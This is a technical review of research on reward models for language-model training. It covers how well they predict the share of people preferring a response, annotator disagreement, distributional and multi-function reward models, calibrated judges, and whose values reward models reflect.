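It is hard to judge how good 79.8% is. Each pair has only one vote, from the person who asked the question, so nobody can calculate how often two voters would agree. If the figure is not inflated, the best possible accuracy must be at least about 80%, so two people voting on the same pair would agree at least 68% of the time. But the PPE votes are public, and Liu and colleagues gathered their data from more than 40 public sources, which may include some of those votes. Any overlap would inflate the figure, because a model that has memorised a vote can predict it even when people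 are evenly split. Frick and colleagues point out that anyone running the benchmark can largely avoid this by collecting new votes.

The two 8B models without extra data learned from the same 26 million pairs, but the one that started from Llama 3.1 predicts 6.7 points more of the votes. Low accuracy can therefore come from the starting model rather than from disagreement between people.

A smaller test in *DualEval* (2026) gives similar numbers. *DualEval* uses reward models to compare language models, so it checks how well two reward models predict people's votes, again excluding ties. A proprietary one predicted 87.5% of votes on mathematics, 73.9% on coding and about 71% to 74% elsewhere. A public one predicted 70.8% on mathematics, 57.3% on coding and 60% to 66% elsewhere. The samples contained only 120 to 376 pairs, so the public model's result on coding is barely distinguishable from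 guessing. Both models did best on mathematics, perhaps because people agree more when one answer is clearly right.

### Predicting frequencies

PPE also tests frequencies, but for pairs of language models rather than pairs of answers. Using votes that compare 20 models, Frick and colleagues calculate how often people prefer each model's answers to each other model's. They then measure how closely these rates correlate with the rates implied by a reward model. But correlation doesn't depend on scale. If people prefer one model to three others 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, predictions of 50%, 70% and 90% correlate perfectly with the real rates. A reward model could therefore score very well on this measure while greatly exaggerating the size of majorities.

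Calibration tests compare predicted choice frequencies directly with observed ones. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out pairs of responses by the difference in their reward model scores and checked how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators should choose it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Models trained only on helpfulness labels matched the predicted frequencies very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident, meaning annotators chose the higher-scoring response more often than predicted.

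This is a good result, considering that a large network can memorise individual labels and become very overconfident. Bai and colleagues typically trained for only one pass through the data, so the model saw each label once. Slight under-confidence is also easy to correct. If annotators choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time when the model predicts 70%, multiplying the score difference by 1.3 raises the prediction to 75% without affecting accuracy.

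The result applies to pairs like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that the scores became unreliable when they trained policies to reach much higher scores. The result also applies to the labels they kept after discarding comparisons where the annotator had chosen the weakest strength of preference. In the example with clear and slight preferences, a model calibrated on the remaining labels would predict that 80% of people prefer A, when only 60% do. The annotators weren't a broad sample of people either. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data.

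The reward models were badly calibrated on some responses that people had written to test them. In one example, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One response is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a detailed explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. They had been trained only on responses written by language models, so these human-written examples were probably unlike anything in their training data.

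A predicted share close to 50% can still be a useful sign that the model may have picked the wrong response. Wang and colleagues had their model abstain on the 30% of pairs where it was least certain which response was better. On the helpfulness pairs of RMB, a benchmark that measures agreement with people or AI judges, its accuracy was 80.8% on all pairs and 88.1% on those it didn't skip. This implies an accuracy of about 64% on the skipped pairs. Their model produces a distribution of scores for each response, but a developer could also have an ordinary model abstain when its scores for the two responses are close.

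### Calibration measured against something else

Some recent papers use "calibration" for properties that have little to do with how many people prefer a response. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. They turned each model's scores for the four responses to a prompt into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. They sorted the probabilities into ten ranges and compared the average prediction in each range with how often those responses were correct. The expected calibration error is the average size of this difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each range. If 600 predictions average 70% and 75% of those responses are correct, and another 400 average 90% and 80% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7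 points.

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Some of this link is probably automatic. If two models both give their top-ranked response a probability of 95%, one that is right 85% of the time is overconfident by 10 points, and one that is right 65% of the time by 30. The link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where one small error can make a response wrong.

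These measurements can't confirm or contradict those of Bai and colleagues, because the correct responses on RewardBench 2 aren't human choices. Suppose that on every prompt, 80% of people would choose the correct answer over a wrong one, and a model predicts this accurately. Its top choice would always be correct, so it would appear under-confident by 20 points on a test based on verified answers, even though its predictions about people are right.

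In another experiment, Thies and colleagues compared several ways of predicting people's preferences, using 602 rankings of films and 170 rankings of German political parties. Training a separate classifier for each pair of options gave the best-calibrated predictions for pairs. When they converted these predictions into one score per option, so that the shares had to follow the Bradley–Terry model, calibration became poor. This suggests that using a single score per option can distort shares in real preferences, though the datasets are small and don't involve comparing texts.

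Balashankar and colleagues use "miscalibrated" in another sense. They took ten prompts, generated 100 responses to each from one policy, and plotted the reward model's scores against the ranks of those scores. They called the model miscalibrated because the points didn't lie on a straight line. This test uses no human labels, and a reward model that predicted every preference share perfectly would fail it if, say, most responses were about equally good and a few were much worse.

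Their remedy replaces each score with the fraction of the policy's responses that it beats. Doubling every score leaves these fractions unchanged but raises a predicted share from 73% to 88%. The procedure may help train a policy, but it discards the sizes of the score differences, which calibration in the usual sense depends on.

### Calibrated but wrong on every pair

A reward model can be calibrated against human choices without correctly predicting how often people choose each response in a given pair. For example, if people choose the first response 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, a model that predicts 70% for every pair is calibrated, but each prediction is off by 20 points.

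Such a model also has the highest possible accuracy, 70%, because no model can be right more than 90% of the time on one half of the pairs or 50% on the other. But it gives every pair a score gap of 0.85, when the true gaps are 2.2 and zero.

The model has a higher average squared error on the labels (0.21) than a model that predicts the true shares (0.17). But a developer who sees 0.21 cannot know that 0.17 was possible. If the true share had been 70% on every pair, the labels would have looked the same, and 0.21 would have been the lowest possible error.

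With one label per pair, a developer can detect the problem only if they know how to group the pairs. For example, if people mostly agree on factual questions and split evenly on poems, checking calibration separately for each type would show that the model is underconfident on facts and overconfident on poems.

Repeated labels reveal the problem without any such guess. If two randomly chosen annotators label each pair, they should agree 58% of the time when the true share is 70% for every pair. If the true share is instead 90% for half the pairs and 50% for the other half, they should agree on 82% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 66% overall. With 1,000 pairs, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this 8-point difference is easy to detect. In general, if the model is calibrated, the agreement rate among pairs with the same predicted share exceeds the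 rate expected if they all had that true share by twice the variance of their true shares.

For any model, the size of the error can be measured by multiplying the two labels' differences from the prediction and averaging the product over all pairs. In this example, the average is 0.04, the square of the 20-point error. Two labels per pair don't identify which pairs the model gets wrong, but more labels can. With ten labels per pair, the first response gets eight or more votes on 93% of the pairs where labelers choose it 90% of the time, but on only 5% of the evenly split pairs.

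Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on ratings of single responses instead of choices. Their model predicts a distribution of ratings for each response, and they compared it with the 0-to-4 ratings that several annotators gave to responses in HelpSteer2. Their baseline was the overall distribution of ratings, which is the same for every response. Like the constant prediction of 70%, this baseline can be right on average but contains no information about individual cases.

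For helpfulness, their model's predictions were an average distance of 0.80 from the real ratings, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. This distance is roughly how many points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures of distance. The model had therefore learned a little about how ratings vary from response to response.

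Some of the remaining distance comes from having so few ratings per response. Suppose annotators are equally likely to give a response a 2 or a 3, and a model predicts exactly that. If only three people rate the response, the average distance is still 0.25, because three ratings can't split evenly. The distances therefore don't measure the model's error alone. The product of two labels' differences from the model's prediction avoids this problem, since it averages zero for a perfect model however few labels each pair has. MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons would be enough to apply it to any existing reward model, but the result would depend on whether the model was supposed to predict the preferences of MultiPref's crowdworkers or of its experts.

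## Do reward models show when people disagree?

A reward model could show that people are split between two responses by giving them nearly equal scores, but most don't. *Diverging Preferences* tested several reward models on datasets that record each annotator's judgement separately, and found that the gap between the two scores was almost as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

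### How often people disagree, and about what

The study used MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, which have three to five annotators each. MultiPref's annotators could call one response significantly better or slightly better, or call the two tied. HelpSteer2 contains ratings instead, so the study counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. It also restored pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out because annotators disagreed too much.

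In the study, preferences on a pair diverge if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Wang and colleagues found annotators on opposite sides in 43% of MultiPref's helpfulness judgements, but fully consistent in 87% of its harmlessness judgements.

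To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and coded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
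| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the language model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The researchers' coding of the disagreements is weak evidence for this, because they inferred the causes from the texts. The texts can't show that an annotator clicked carelessly, but almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a difference in taste can nearly always seem to be the cause. Mistakes could also cause a lot of disagreement. If everyone preferred the same response in every pair but each annotator clicked the wrong one 10% of the time, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs.

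### Confident scores on contested pairs

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two published reward models on MultiPref. For the Bradley–Terry models, the table gives the average predicted share for the response the model scored higher. For the others, it gives the average score gap.

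| Reward model | Test pairs | No annotator prefers the minority response | Most annotators call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Nemotron, 70B (score gap) | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |
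| Least squares, combined ratings (score gap) | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Least squares, every rating (score gap) | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Even when most annotators called a pair a tie, Skywork predicted on average that 76% of people would prefer the response it scored higher. Some of this comes from how the study measured confidence. It used the predicted share for whichever response the model scored higher, which can't fall below 50%, so a model that erred by 10 points in either direction on evenly split pairs would average 60%.

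This can't explain why diverging pairs get larger score gaps than ties. The least-squares model fitted to combined ratings gave diverging pairs an average gap of 1.22 points, closer to the 1.57 for agreed pairs than to the 0.86 for ties. The gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. One plausible reason is that length and format strongly affect scores and are also what people most often disagree about.

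### Majority labels and soft labels

Developers often combine several annotators' labels into one majority label before training. This exaggerates the size of the majority. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will prefer A 65% of the time. With more annotators per label, that figure approaches 100%. A model fitted to majority labels therefore overestimates the share of people who prefer A, even with unlimited data.

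A soft label is the fraction of annotators who chose a response. If three of four annotators chose A and the model predicts a share g, the log loss is

−0.75 log g − 0.25 log(1 − g)

This equals the average loss over the four separate labels, so training on soft labels and training on every label have the same target, the preference share.

Using every label made the models in *Diverging Preferences* less confident but not much better at telling agreed pairs from ties. For the least-squares model, the average gap shrank by a factor of 2.3 on agreed pairs and 2.5 on ties.

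Lower confidence can still make predicted shares more accurate. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels, then tested them on the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE. Training on MultiPref gave a mean squared error of 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Training on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, gave errors of 0.267 and 0.285. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.25, so three of the four models did worse than that baseline, even though the models picked the winner 57% to 61% of the time. On RewardBench, soft labels raised accuracy for the model trained on HelpSteer3 but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.7% for the one trained on MultiPref.

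A single annotator can also supply a soft label by giving a graded answer. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) count "slightly better" as 0.75 and "same" as 0.5 in the log loss. Their theory requires these numbers to average to the preference share. When they do, finer labels have the same target as plain choices but usually less noise. For example, if the true share is 80%, plain choices have a variance of 0.16. If 60% of annotators answer "better" (1) and 40% answer "same" (0.5), the average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06.

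The condition fails if annotators use "slightly better" in its ordinary sense. If everyone finds A slightly better, every label is 0.75, although 100% of people prefer A. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators would then be estimating other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, and the labels would be only as accurate as those estimates.

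### Scores with a spread

Nearly equal scores can mean that everyone finds two responses about equally good, or that half of people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A distributional reward model is designed to separate these cases by predicting a range of possible scores for each response.

In the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The score then follows a normal distribution. Its spread represents how much the response's value varies with hidden context, so it need not shrink as the data grow. The predicted preference share is the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's:

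share of A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises log loss, as it does for a Bradley–Terry model. Two pairs can have the same mean gap but very different shares:

| Mean gap | σ of each response | Predicted share for A | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 2.54 |
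| 1 | 2 | 64% | 0.45 | 1.02 |

A Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1 would predict 73% for both.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps. The categorical version instead gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It predicts the share that prefers A by adding the probabilities of all the combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. If A is equally likely to score 0 or 4, and B always scores 1, the predicted share is 50%, although A's average score is twice B's.

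Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the effect of hidden context by explained variance, or r². They divide the variance of the mean scores across responses by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response's score distribution. If the means have a variance of 4 and the distributions have an average variance of 1, r² is 0.8. They calculate r² for models trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, or both.

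| Training labels | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixture, as expected when the model can't see which instruction an annotator followed. An r² value is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other.

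The spread also helped the models reject harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. It penalises a response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, and both of the other models did worse than that when responses were ranked by the mean. Ranking by the 1st percentile lowered the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and from 32.1% to 13.4% for the categorical model. Accuracy on helpfulness labels fell by two percentage points for the mean-and-variance model and didn't change for the categorical model.

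### Choices don't determine the mean and the spread

A predicted share of 64% can come from a mean gap of 1 with standard deviations of 2, or from a gap of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5. People differ widely about the responses in the first case and much less in the second.

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the shares unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by fixing the amount of noise in advance. Because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell from choices alone which prompts divide people most. Using r² doesn't solve this, because a multiplier cancels out of r² only if it is the same for every prompt. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on choices alone, its means and spreads were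 strongly correlated, and it predicted preferences about as well as a Bradley–Terry model.

Graded labels supply some of the missing information. The mean-and-variance model in *Diverging Preferences* draws a score from each response's distribution and converts the difference between the two scores into a label. A difference smaller than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. With a mean gap of 1 and standard deviations of 2, the model predicts that 43% of annotators significantly prefer A and 19% significantly prefer B. With a gap of 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.5, the figures are 4% and 1%. Graded labels can therefore distinguish a divisive pair from two nearly equal responses, if annotators mean the same thing by "significantly".

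This model also corrects an error from treating the two draws as independent. Suppose half of people value a poem at 10 and the other half at 0, and everyone values a corrected version one point higher. Everyone prefers the correction, but independent draws put it ahead only 75% of the time, because they sometimes compare one person's value for the corrected poem with another person's value for the original. During training, the model allows for a correlation between the draws, based on how many annotators called the pair a tie. Ties are an imperfect guide, since nobody would call these two poems a tie even though people's values for them are perfectly correlated.

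Fang and colleagues instead add labels, called anchors, that record whether a single response's score is above each of two fixed thresholds. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal quantiles of the proportions above the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 16% put it above 2, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the proportions are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

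Fang and colleagues took their anchors from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. The spread can measure human disagreement only if the anchor labels vary with the same hidden context as people's choices. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its anchors contain no direct information about how people differ.

With training on MultiPref, adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the anchored models had also been trained on the judgements of stronger models, which could account for much of the gain. Results on human votes were mixed. One anchored model trained on MultiPref picked the winner 58.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. With training on PersonalLLM, a dataset labelled by reward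 models, the best anchored model had a log loss of 0.680 on the votes, compared with 0.729 for Bradley–Terry with soft labels and 1.251 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693.

### Finding the contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models can identify the pairs on which people strongly disagree. Its measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the test treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, it used the gap between the two means minus a multiple of the two standard deviations. For the classifier, which predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, it used the probability that one annotator would give a response a 1 and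 another a 5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 65.1% | 0.494 | | |
| Nemotron, 70B | 63.8% | 0.400 | | |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Least squares, combined ratings | | | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Least squares, every rating | | | 67.5% | 0.481 |
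| Mean and variance, plain choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset beat a standard reward model at predicting disagreement by about 0.16, with similar accuracy. This result is also better evidence than the hand-coding that the disagreements aren't all careless clicks, because a model couldn't predict disagreements from the text if they were equally likely on every pair.

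But the comparison understates how much information ordinary scores contain. An AUROC of 0.400 means Nemotron's score gaps were usually larger on contested pairs. Treating large gaps as the sign of disagreement would raise its AUROC to 0.600, close to the 0.615 of the best distributional model on MultiPref. A developer could discover this from a few hundred pairs with repeated labels. The researchers gave the mean-and-variance models similar help, using 500 pairs to choose how much weight to give the standard deviations.

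No model could reach an AUROC of 1, because a few annotators can agree or disagree by chance. Suppose 90% of people prefer the same response on half the pairs and 60% do on the other half, and a pair counts as contested unless all four annotators agree. A model that predicted these percentages exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.76.

The rating classifier can help clean up tests for language models, many of which use another language model to judge the answers. On MultiPref, one such judge declared a winner on 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones, so it gave no sign of the disagreement. The researchers used their classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real requests, by how divisive the answers were likely to be. Among the 50 most divisive, they found 21 where people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply or refuse. WildBench's judge preferred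 the compliant answer in all 21.

### Distributions with several peaks

Wang and colleagues use a diffusion reward model, which lets them avoid choosing a shape for the distribution in advance. A small extra network takes as input a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. In training, they add random noise to a known rating, and the network learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times with different starting noise gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values.

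Human ratings of the same response often form separate clusters. In HelpSteer2, 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. The model's distributions had separate peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other, 56% of those whose ratings were further apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings.

Separate peaks are more common when people disagree, but they are a poor indicator of disagreement for any one response. If the percentages hold across the dataset, only about 53% of the responses with separate peaks had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all responses. The ratings may miss some real disagreement because each response has only a few.

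Taking the spread of scores into account barely improved the model's choice of the best response. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each mean score, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Averaged over several benchmarks, the diffusion model scored 66.2, compared with 62.3 for an ordinary model that they say had the same training data and starting model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better mean scores, not from using the spread.

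### A set of reward functions

Another way to represent disagreement is to use several ordinary reward functions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, each function has a weight, and the predicted share of people who prefer response A to response B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher. For example, if three equally weighted functions rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, they predict that 67% of people prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 67% prefer C to A, a cycle that no single reward function can represent.

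The paper proves that a small set is enough for a good approximation. One way to see why is to draw k annotators at random and give each one a reward function that matches their preferences. If p is the true share of annotators who prefer one response in a pair to the other, the set's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions therefore has a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, however many annotators or responses there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even with a single prompt and known preference shares.

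The functions don't have to correspond to real groups of people. A set of functions based on either the 55/40/5 population or the alternative population with the same preference shares would be perfectly calibrated. The paper accepts this and aims only to match the shares.

A calibrated set could include functions with extreme views. The paper proves a limit on the total weight of functions that disagree with people much more often than the best single function does, but this limit offers little protection when people are divided. In MultiPref, an average of only 63% of annotators choose the majority response, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. No function can disagree three times as often as that, and the theorem allows functions that disagree twice as often to have all the weight.

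The researchers build a set by training one function at a time on soft labels. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and the first function ranks A higher. The prediction is then 100%, which is 30 points too high. The next function is trained on this error of −0.3, so it learns to rank B higher. Refitting the weights gives 0.7 to the first function and 0.3 to the second, which matches the split. The researchers did this for MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, and the gains tapered off at around six.

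The single-function baseline is easy to beat, because the paper treats a single function as predicting that either everyone or nobody prefers A. On a 70/30 pair, its squared error is at least 0.09, whereas predicting 50% would give 0.04. Predicting 50% does better whenever the majority is below 75%, and the average majority is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The results show that the set can represent divided opinion better than a unanimous prediction can. It would be more informative to compare the set with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same soft labels, because that model can predict 70% with one function.

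### Judges that state the share

The judges that Li and colleagues trained to write down preference shares don't have to give each response a score, so they can represent any set of shares. For one of the two language models, a much simpler method, temperature scaling, did nearly as well as the best of these judges. It takes the probabilities an untrained judge gives to the answers "A" and "B" and corrects the judge's confidence by dividing the log odds by a single number, chosen using separate labelled pairs. The table gives the mean squared error against the test shares and the expected calibration error.

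| Judge | Squared error, Gemma | Calibration error, Gemma | Squared error, Qwen | Calibration error, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Untrained, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Trained with squared-error reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

For Gemma, most of the improvement in predicted shares came from correcting overconfidence, which can be done by adjusting one number. Training had a clearer advantage in reducing the effect of response order. If a judge gives A 70% when A comes first, it should also give A 70% when A comes second. When untrained judges wrote down a confidence level, swapping the order changed A's percentage by an average of 22 points for Gemma and 35 for Qwen. Training reduced both to about 10.

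Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied the labels in these tests, so the results don't establish that the judges can predict how people divide. Li and colleagues' only test on human labels used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority on 73.2% of these, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, an early model used as a judge. Li and colleagues didn't report the error in the predicted shares, although three labels per pair would be enough to estimate it.

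## Whose preferences do reward models track?

A reward model can predict exactly what share of its annotators prefer one response to another and still be wrong about the population whose preferences matter, because the annotators may differ from that population. It can also be wrong about the annotators themselves, because when their labels contain little information about a kind of response, its score depends heavily on the pretrained language model it was built from. Recruiting different annotators helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

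Suppose half of a population is over 50, but they supply only a tenth of the labels. Among people over 50, 80% prefer response A to B, compared with 30% of younger people. Then 55% of the population prefers A (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), but only 35% of the labels favor it (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the labels scores A 0.62 lower than B, whereas the population's preferences imply a score 0.20 higher.

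Survey statisticians correct for this with weights. Each label's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the labels, which gives 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older annotators and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for younger ones. Multiplying each label's log loss by its weight brings the fitted share back to 55%. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on the few labels from older people. With 1,000 labels, 100 of them from older people, the result is only about as precise as one based on 540 labels from a random sample of the population.

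### Comparing scores with survey answers

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven public reward models with the answers that Americans in 60 demographic groups gave to Pew Research Center survey questions, as collected in OpinionQA. For each of 493 questions, each reward model scored every possible answer as if it were a chatbot's response. Elle converted the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for that question. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for "good", "neither" and "bad" become 67%, 24% and 9%.

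The alignment between a model and a group depends on how far the model's percentages would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible match. If 50% of a group answer "good", 30% "neither" and 20% "bad", the model in the example has an alignment of 0.86 with them.

The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 and supporters of neither main party also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly. The models ranked groups fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). They were most consistent for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80). The correlations for region and education were only about 0.45 and 0.42, so the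 findings about Southerners and less educated people are less secure than the one about income. The correlation for US citizenship was 0.05, but with only two groups to rank, that figure results when five of the seven models favour the same group.

Elle repeated the comparison on PRISM, where participants rated chatbots' responses in live conversations. Alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the model. The order of the groups was less consistent across models, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 for the characteristics listed. Participants wrote their own prompts, so differences between groups may partly reflect what they asked.

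I think a flaw in the alignment measure affects both the levels and the rankings. A model that gave "good", "neither" and "bad" identical scores would predict 33% for each, and its alignment with the group in the example would be 0.85, almost the same as before. Doubling the original scores would lower the alignment to 0.72 without changing which answer scores highest. A model can therefore have high alignment just because its scores are close together. Such a model will also align better with groups whose answers are spread out than with groups whose members mostly agree. If poorer Americans give more varied answers than people with strong ideologies, all seven models could rank the groups alike without sharing any opinion. Ranking the groups by how close their answers are to an even split would show how much of the 0.67 this effect explains.

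### Do survey answers predict scores on ordinary prompts?

Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to users' requests, and their scores can be unreliable on text unlike that training data, such as the survey answer "a somewhat good thing". Elle varied the wording and layout of the prompt and found that the ranking of answers remained stable, but tested this on only one survey question.

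People may also not want a chatbot to share their opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help. For each prompt, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular, and one was balanced. Many people leaned clearly one way, but in every country their average choices clustered around the balanced response. Someone with firm views on immigration may still prefer an even-handed answer about it. A reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would look badly aligned with that person on an opinion survey.

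Other studies give little reason to expect one test of a reward model's leanings to predict another. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared pairs of political statements and found that public reward models scored the left-leaning ones higher on average. The lean was stronger in larger models, though their training data also differed. Neither this result nor Elle's ranking of groups could have been deduced from the other. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five models in depth and found that the one that looked least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A survey test can reveal that a model has leanings, but a developer has to test the model on ordinary requests to know how it treats them.

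A more direct approach is to check whose choices a model predicts best. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) did this for political choices, using six fine-tuned language models rather than reward models. Because liberals outnumbered conservatives, the researchers retrained the models on balanced samples, and all six predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists. The difference could come from bias in the models, or liberals may agree with one another more, which would make their choices easier for any model to predict. Judging whether the difference is unfair would require knowing the highest possible accuracy for each group.

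### The same labels on different base models

The best evidence that reward models depart from their annotators comes from experiments that keep the labels fixed and change the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

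One study tested ten leading reward models on different wordings of the same question. Models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher than models built on Llama did, while Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and autonomy higher. The difference is one of degree, since even Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring answers (3.7 and 2.3 on average, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models). The base models showed the same differences before reward modelling, judging by the probabilities they gave to these words.

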